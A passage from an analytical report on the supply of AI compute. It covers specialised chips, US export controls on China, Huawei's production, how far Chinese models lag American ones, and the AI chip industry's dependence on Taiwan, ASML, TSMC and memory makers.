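Supporters can reply that neuromorphic chips have produced limited results because their funding has been small. GPUs also played a minor role in AI before 2012, and companies have a reason to look for alternatives as electricity becomes a tighter constraint. Rager and Webster cite estimates that calculating inside the memory could improve speed and energy efficiency a hundredfold. Abreu and colleagues point to a possible use in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, because Loihi 2 performed best when generating text and its energy use per token stayed constant as the text grew longer.

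The sceptics' best evidence comes from the market. Peake lists neuromorphic chips among the many designs in serious development, but not among those that have won real deployment, which are GPUs, Google's and Amazon's chips, and the inference chips of Cerebras and Groq. Conventional designers have also adopted some of the ideas that make the brain efficient. NorthPole keeps memory close to its processing units, GPUs use numbers with fewer and fewer bits, and many large models activate only some of their weights for each word. These models skip the other weights in large blocks, which suits a GPU, instead of one neuron at a time.

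On this evidence, brain-like ideas seem likely to matter more than brain-like chips, at least for large models. Chips like Loihi could do well in small devices, and a breakthrough in training can't be ruled out. But for neuromorphic chips to limit a delay in the next few years, they would need to be able to train large models now, and none has done so.

### The specialised chips that succeeded

Google's TPU succeeded with a less radical idea, which was to speed up the matrix multiplication that researchers were already using. Each TPU passes numbers through a large grid of simple calculators, so it fetches a number once and uses it many times. This reduces the memory problem without needing silent neurons. The first version, from 2015, ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU and with 80 times the energy efficiency, by Peake's account. It could only run networks that had already been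 trained. Google added training with the second version in 2017, the same year Nvidia added matrix units to its data-centre GPUs.

By 2025 Google's TPU v7 could do 50 times as many operations per second as v2, a gain of about 1.6x a year. Google links TPUs into groups called pods, which grew 36-fold over the same period, from 256 chips to 9,216. Nearly half the growth in a pod's computing power, on a logarithmic scale, came from buying and connecting more chips, so even the most successful specialised design still needed rising spending.

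TPUs met the criteria on which neuromorphic chips do badly. Google trains its Gemini models on them. It could justify making a specialized chip before it had outside customers because it had the money, the software engineers and enough work of its own. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs.

Non-Nvidia chips now supply well over a third of new AI compute. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* gives Epoch AI's estimates for April to June 2026:

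| Chip designer | Share of AI compute shipped |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% |
| Google | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 4.6% |
| AMD | 4.1% |
| Huawei | 3.2% |

These shares count each chip by its peak rate of 8-bit operations, which is a reasonable measure for training, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that actual performance can differ from the specification. Rivals' share looks smaller for agentic inference (running finished models on long, multi-step tasks), where memory and the links between chips matter more. A Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), puts Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about 73% of the world's capacity for such work in mid-2026, though only 50% of peak compute. Google's newest TPU accounts for about 14% of that capacity. These capacity figures are modelled, and in one check Nvidia's best chip delivered only about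 half the predicted output.

Nvidia's rivals may gain share. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, recently doubled its TPU compute by shipping about 65% more chips, and more powerful ones. Measured by peak operations, its output in the third quarter of 2026 equals about 200,000 Hala Points. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) describes a J.P. Morgan count of the computing deals that big AI labs have announced for 2026 and later, in which Nvidia GPUs make up only 28% of the total. But the count measures electrical power, not computing power, and companies don't always build what they announce.

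### One vendor's failure and a wider shock

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Investors quickly bid up the shares of AMD and Broadcom, expecting them to gain business. Nobody lost any chips, and Nvidia had already planned its products for several years ahead, so the event is better evidence of investors' expectations than of the supply of compute.

By a rough calculation, if Nvidia shipped nothing for a year and its rivals shipped only what they had planned, the world's stock of AI compute would end the year about six months behind its normal growth. The stock, measured by peak operations, grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Assuming it would otherwise do so again, the rivals would supply 37.5% of the expected new chips, so the stock would grow only 1.6x. If rivals could replace half of Nvidia's missing output, the delay would shrink to less than three months.

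How much of Nvidia's supply AMD and Google could replace depends on the factories. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so AMD and Google have no large stocks of unsold chips. TSMC could in principle give them Nvidia's production slots, but new orders take months to become chips. Buyers would then have to move their software. AMD acknowledges that its programming tools and Nvidia's aren't directly interchangeable, and the investment strategist Anna Wu calls such moves slow and costly. Using several vendors does protect a company against a failure confined to one of them. Anthropic, which already uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, would find switching easier than a company that had bought only from Nvidia.

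It protects much less against a shock that the vendors share, such as trouble at TSMC. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and, as Epoch AI notes, takes Broadcom's orders for Google's TPUs. Custom chips, like Nvidia's, also depend on outside finance. Broadcom has guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs, so a lending freeze could stop TPU orders along with GPU orders. A legal limit on the number of operations in a training run would apply whichever chip performed them.

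## United States export controls on chips for China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, regardless of who designed the chips. The policy is the closest thing to an experiment in cutting compute, because it restricts one large group of AI developers but not the others. Amodei thinks such controls could delay autocracies by a few years. After four years of controls, Chinese companies have a small share of the world's AI compute, yet their best models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average.

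### Chips, links and equipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. A BIS press release from October 2023, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, gives their purpose as countering China's military modernisation. The first rules, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips. According to a summary on JD Supra, they also covered the equipment that Chinese companies needed to make their own.

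The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because a company training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results and sit idle while they wait. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the links on the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and leaving the processors unchanged. It could sell these versions in China until October 2023. According to Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, slower links made AI development slower and more expensive but didn't stop it.

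BIS then dropped link speed and adopted a measure of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The measure starts from total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 2,000 by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000, and dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 20. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and so did some weaker chips with a high density, to stop buyers getting round the limit with many small chips. BIS also extended the licensing to more countries, to catch chips routed to China through other countries.

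Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but has faster memory. That makes it much better at running finished models than at training new ones, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory.

In December 2024, BIS also introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI accelerator (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The same package added 140 companies and other bodies to a trade blacklist.

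### From the H20 to the H200

In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it left the older controls on China in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July. The think tank IFP reported that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese chips.

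In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which does more than six times as much arithmetic as the H20. Under the terms reported in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each chip travels from Taiwan to the United States for inspection and a 25% duty before going on to China. A January 2026 rule also limited shipments to half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

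This time Beijing delayed the sales. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports in March that China would allow imports of the chips. By May the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason and that it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter.

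An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. The chips in Hong Kong therefore equal about two thirds of the compute that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, should produce in 2026. Some of China's present shortage is due to Beijing's own choice rather than the American controls.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict these rentals. Suppliers will need a licence to send chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's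 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100s, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports.

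### How much compute China has

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Losing full access to Nvidia's chips was therefore a serious shock.

Estimates of China's current share of the world's AI compute differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025 and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the compute that Chinese companies rent and arrives at about an eighth of the world total.

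Smuggled and rented chips are the least certain parts of China's compute supply. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. For rented compute, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than four times the compute located in China. If the true figure is close to that, the export controls limited China's access to compute much less than the ownership figures suggest.

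Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably have had much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would therefore have struggled to match American budgets. Kyle Chan told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers lack capital as well as compute. The controls have surely reduced China's compute, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

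### Huawei's output and its limits

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In computing power, Huawei's output for the year equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

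Memory is the main limit. The factories that make China's processors could support more chips than its memory makers can, so Huawei has had to use whatever memory it could get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

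If each 950 counts as half an H100, Huawei's older 910Cs provide nearly 40% of the year's compute, and Huawei can't keep making them for long. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

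Huawei has lost its best source of processors. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in Huawei's 910C chips, but the newer 950 relies mostly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. However, all the chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time, while distant chips in Huawei's larger systems share connections that can become congested.

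Huawei's chips are more competitive for running finished models than for training them. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but only about 30% as much arithmetic. Huawei's software could also improve quickly, because Chinese labs short of compute have good reason to help fix it.

More smuggling would help China only to a limited extent. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, while Nvidia should make the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028. China still hasn't replaced the chips it lost, despite having a large market, a determined government and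 four years' warning.

### How far behind Chinese models are

China trails the United States by much less in AI capability than in compute. According to Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a second indication of China's lag. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it identified the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of simulated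 re-estimates of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did considerably worse on the network attack. AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

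The true lag may be longer. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index. American companies also don't always release their best models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the measured gap also depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it or just below it, since models arrive weeks or months apart.

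None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been without them. Epoch AI's record starts in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it includes no earlier lag for comparison. Open models and Chinese models are also different groups, since OpenAI and Google have released open models and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. AISI tested only two models on one kind of skill. A four-month lag also represents a larger difference in ability when the leading models are improving faster.

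### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known evidence that the controls had failed. In its technical report, DeepSeek said that the final training had taken 2.8 million hours on H800s and cost about $5.6 million, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. The compute is easy to check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token:

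6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 4, released seven months later, took about 150 times as much.

Much of the saving came from using only about a twentieth of the parameters at a time, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which H800s process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and compressed the model's record of earlier text. To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating. The 2022 rule made that work necessary, and it seems to have added more to DeepSeek's engineering time than to its training time.

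DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the final training run. The company said it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries. The 2,048 H800s used to train V3 would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. Final training runs generally use a minority of a company's R&D compute, so developing V3 probably cost at least several times $5.6 million.

V3 also departed from the trend less than it seemed to. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 6.4 times as much compute and scores lower on Epoch AI's index. A 6.4-fold reduction over 21 months is about 2.9x a year, close to the usual estimate for algorithmic progress, though V3's higher score means the real gain was somewhat larger.

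DeepSeek itself has described limited compute as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. That explanation could be self-serving, but the compute figures support it. V3.2, which builds on V3, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, only about a quarter more than V3 took a year earlier, while frontier training compute normally grows about fivefold in a year.

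DeepSeek has had trouble doing without American chips. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware. US officials have since claimed that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and The Indian Express describes a study that claims to have found numerical traces of Blackwell in the published weights of leading Chinese models. If the study is right, those models are poor evidence of what a company can do without advanced American chips.

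### Failure, delay or imitation

People who think the controls have failed point to Chinese models' short lag in capability and to Huawei's growth. Jensen Huang argued, while he ran Nvidia, that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Officials in Washington seem to have partly accepted this by late 2025, and they hoped that H200 sales would slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang was right about the incentive, since Chinese chipmakers can now sell whatever they produce. But Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this gap is a reason to keep the controls. The controls have so far failed to keep Chinese models years behind, if that was the aim, but they have done much better at keeping China's share of the world's compute small.

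Another view is that the controls take years to have their full effect. Stratechery argued in October 2023 that China's capabilities in 2030 and beyond were what mattered. A country that can't buy or make better chips falls further behind every year that chips elsewhere improve, so a ban that has little effect at first can have a large effect later. The history fits this view well. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023, buy foreign HBM until December 2024 and rent computing power on a large scale until November 2026, and they built today's models with what they obtained in those years.

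If that view is right, the lag should widen in 2027 and 2028. The evidence so far is mixed. The gap Epoch AI measures between open and closed models has grown slightly, from three months to four, while the gap AISI measures on cyber tasks has shrunk. There is some reason to doubt a theory if its confirmation is always a few years away. But the HBM stockpile is nearly gone and the new rule restricts renting, so the next two years should be a fairly good test, unless the US and China agree to allow the H200s in.

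Chinese developers get more from their compute than later release dates alone would explain. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, just below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7 in that time, and even 10x a year would have reduced it by a factor of only about 3, leaving a factor of at least nearly four unexplained. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative and public tests may overstate Kimi's ability, but imitation is a plausible explanation for much of the remaining gap.

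A follower can imitate by reading published research, by skipping experiments once a rival's product has shown which approach works, and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did so much worse than American ones on cyber attacks. Presumably a model trained this way learns little about questions the stronger model refuses to answer.

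Imitation would also explain why the lag hasn't grown steadily. If Chinese labs had started level with American ones in January 2023 and had since progressed half as fast, using only their own research, they would now be nearly two years behind. The largest gap Epoch AI has recorded is 14 months, even though the model of a sudden tenfold loss of compute implies a far greater slowdown than a halving. Either compute matters less than it does in that model, or much of the Chinese labs' progress has come from imitating the leaders. The second seems more likely, given what DeepSeek has said about its own shortage of compute, and it is compatible with the controls having a greater effect later.

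### A cut to one follower and a worldwide cut

Developers can rely on imitation only while someone else is ahead. During the controls' first four years, American companies multiplied their compute, ran the expensive experiments and released models that others could learn from. If every company lost most of its compute at once, there would be no stronger model to distil and no well-supplied foreign data centre to rent from. Chinese developers' success under the controls is therefore evidence of how well followers can cope with a compute shortage, but it shows very little about how fast the leaders could progress during one.

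The controls also barely reduced the world's total compute. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so when Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it can usually sell it elsewhere. After the November 2026 rule, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia might lose $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the backlog of orders was large enough that total revenue would not suffer. If she is right, the rule will mostly redirect chips from Chinese companies to their competitors.

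Suppose, for example, that American labs reach a new level of capability every 12 months and Chinese labs reach it seven months later. Export controls that doubled the Chinese lag to 14 months would delay China by seven months without slowing the American labs. A worldwide shock that doubled the time American labs needed for each level would delay the first level by a year, the second by two years and the third by three. Chinese labs could stay seven months behind throughout, so measuring only the lag would miss the slowdown.

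## Dependence on Taiwan and a few chip suppliers

Export controls mostly change who gets AI chips, whereas trouble at one of the few companies that make them would reduce the supply for everyone. In his 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that chip factories were so few and so expensive that states could slow progress in computing by regulating them.

### Branwen's argument

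Branwen was mainly interested in brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. He cited estimates that this would take at least 10^18 operations a second, and possibly vastly more, so it depended on Moore's law continuing. AI written from scratch might need much less computing power, so slower hardware would delay brain emulation more than it delayed other AI.

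He compared the industry to a bow tie because many companies design chips and many products contain them, but all the designs pass through a few factories in the middle. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty companies could make chips with the old 130-nanometre process, but only five could use the 20 to 22-nanometre processes that were then the most advanced.

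Branwen argued that if companies responded to regulation by building smaller factories in more places, progress would still slow, because large factories have such a cost advantage that chips from small ones would be far more expensive. He also argued that the smooth record of Moore's law doesn't show that it would withstand regulation, since for sixty years nobody had seriously tried to stop it and governments had often subsidised it.

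The industry has become more concentrated since then. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make the most advanced processors. Among foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, TSMC's share of revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's share had reached 72.5%, while Samsung's had fallen from 9.4% in 2024 to 5.9%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

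States have also started to use this concentration, though not as Branwen imagined. The United States is trying to slow China by restricting its access to chips and chipmaking machines, and Lawfare suggests that Beijing might look for ways to slow American AI in return. No state has tried to slow chipmaking everywhere, and several are paying for more of it. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion plus a 25% tax credit, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors*.

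Branwen was too pessimistic about whether anyone would keep paying for ever more expensive chip factories. He cited simple economic models in which construction stopped between 2015 and 2025. TSMC planned to invest more than $52 billion in 2026 alone. He also thought that AI written from scratch might need only modest hardware, but it has turned out to need more computing power than almost anything else. His argument about factories therefore now applies better to AI than to brain emulation.

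### From lithography machine to finished chip

AI chips depend on four kinds of supplier that are hard to replace. The replacement times below are rough judgements, based mostly on how long companies have taken to build similar capacity.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of supply | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | A decade or more |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% | 4–5 years |
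| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | 2–3 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most | 1–3 years |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air absorbs this light, so the machine works in a vacuum, and it steers the light with very smooth mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, for about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML also relies on critical suppliers, including Carl Zeiss for the optics and VDL for the parts that move the wafer, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*

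ASML began its EUV programme in 1997 (ASML, *Making EUV*), but products containing EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019 (VerWey, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). TrendForce (2026) reported in September that China had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* gives 2030 as a realistic date for the first chips, while ASML's chief executive, who has an interest in the answer, says it will take "many, many years".

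If ASML stopped deliveries, factories could keep using their existing machines, at least until these needed parts or servicing. The immediate effect would be slower growth. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028 but says it still won't meet demand in either year, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

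TSMC then makes the processors, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity to make processors of this kind. Samsung already ships 2-nanometre chips, but engineers tailor each design to one manufacturer's process. Moving a large AI chip from TSMC to Samsung would mean redesigning and retesting it, which typically takes a year or more. Building a new factory takes longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

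High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes almost entirely from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies also lead the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, with 88% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. China's CXMT had another 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out and that some customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

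About eight weeks before shipment, the processor and its memory go to advanced packaging. TSMC places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose wiring is much denser than an ordinary circuit board's, a method it calls CoWoS. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, by the estimates that Epoch AI uses. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* says that TSMC wants to reach 140,000 by the end of 2026 and that Nvidia has secured about half of that year's output. Packaging is therefore the easiest of the four steps to expand, though a newcomer would need longer than TSMC, which already knew the process well.

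### Who goes without in a shortage

The chip shortage of 2020–2023 hurt carmakers far more than AI developers. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and makers of laptops and other electronics took the manufacturing capacity. When car sales recovered, carmakers couldn't get enough chips. A Goldman Sachs analysis cited in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review found that the shortage had affected more than 169 industries by April 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year. Most buyers could get chips again by late 2022, but some carmakers still had trouble getting them into 2023.

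Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled during the shortage, from $6.7 billion in the year to January 2021 to $15 billion in the year to January 2023. Manufacturers also shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips in a single year of the shortage. Cars mostly use older, cheaper kinds of chip, so the shortage is weak evidence of what would happen if the most advanced factories stopped.

On 3 April 2024, Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years briefly stopped some of those factories. TSMC said that more than 70% of its equipment was running again within ten hours and all of it within three days. It scrapped some half-finished wafers and expected to make up most of the lost production in the same quarter. TSMC estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, or just under $100 million, and AI buyers lost almost nothing. The quick recovery is reassuring about earthquakes of this size, but the epicentre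 was off the east coast, and a similar earthquake closer to TSMC's main factories in the west could do more damage.

The memory shortage of 2026 has lasted much longer. Prices began rising steeply in the second half of 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Shipments grew only about 4% from the previous quarter, so most of the extra revenue came from higher prices. Supply has grown, but much more slowly than demand, and the main new DRAM factories won't open until 2028.

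AI companies helped cause this shortage, but so far it has hurt other buyers more. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for the memory used in phones and PCs. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026, while HBM prices were lower than a year before. According to TechSpot, Apple had $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors waiting at TSMC because it couldn't get enough memory to go with them.

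That advantage may be shrinking. HBM prices are now catching up with those of ordinary DRAM, and Nvidia has reduced the amount of HBM planned for its Rubin Ultra chip, according to a headline in 鉅亨網's *記憶體「三國」掀變局*. Still, AI buyers can afford a large increase in memory prices. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by late 2025, but the four leading American designers spent only $52 billion on all their components that year. Nvidia's data-centre business now earns more than that in two months.

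In a shortage, AI companies can use their wealth to get more supply only if there are other buyers to outbid. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025, so if wafers ran short, they could outbid phone and PC makers for capacity. But they used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. When packaging ran short in late 2024 and early 2025, they had hardly anyone to outbid and had to wait for TSMC to expand. That shortage did affect AI developers, though their supply still grew.

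### Losing production in Taiwan

Losing Taiwan would be a much larger disruption than any of these. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts Taiwan's share of chip manufacturing at over 60%, and at over 90% for the most advanced chips. Fortune (2023) puts Taiwan's share of the semiconductor industry at only 30%, probably because it counts all of the industry's revenue, much of which goes to companies that design chips.

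The loss of AI chip supply would initially be almost total, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC for packaging. Chips already in production wouldn't help much, because both the 16-week and 8-week stages take place mainly in Taiwan. Memory supply would also fall, because Micron makes much of its DRAM there and SK hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest HBM.

Published estimates of the damage cover the whole economy. The research firm Rhodium Group put the cost of a blockade alone at $2 trillion, according to Fortune. A more recent estimate in Insurance Journal (2026) assumes a war between the United States and China in which trade between them and their closest partners probably collapses. In that scenario, GDP would fall by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States in the first year. A recession that deep would make it much harder to raise money for new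 data centres, so even a company that could find chips might afford fewer of them.

A blockade and a war could have very different effects on AI. If a blockade ended after three months with the factories intact, AI developers would lose about three months of new chips, plus those TSMC would have made while it was restarting. If a war destroyed the factories or scattered their engineers, other countries would have to replace what was lost. If Taiwan's factories had 150 EUV machines (an illustrative figure), replacing them would take ASML's entire output for more than two years at its recent rate of about 70 a year.

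### Chips already in data centres

If chip deliveries stopped, AI companies could continue training models on the chips they already had. Installed chips need electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, but not the factory that made them. However, the companies' computing capacity would stop growing, and they would lose the spare capacity that lets them serve more customers without taking chips away from research.

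When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs or GPU memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, about 8% of the chips would fail each year, though this probably overstates permanent losses because a restart or repair fixes some faults. Data centres could also use parts from broken machines to keep others running.

Chips become outdated mostly for economic reasons. At the recent rate of improvement, a new chip does about 3.3 times as much computation per dollar as one three years older, and owners replace the old one to save power and space. If they couldn't buy new chips, they would have little reason to retire working ones, and chips normally scrapped after five years might run for seven or eight.

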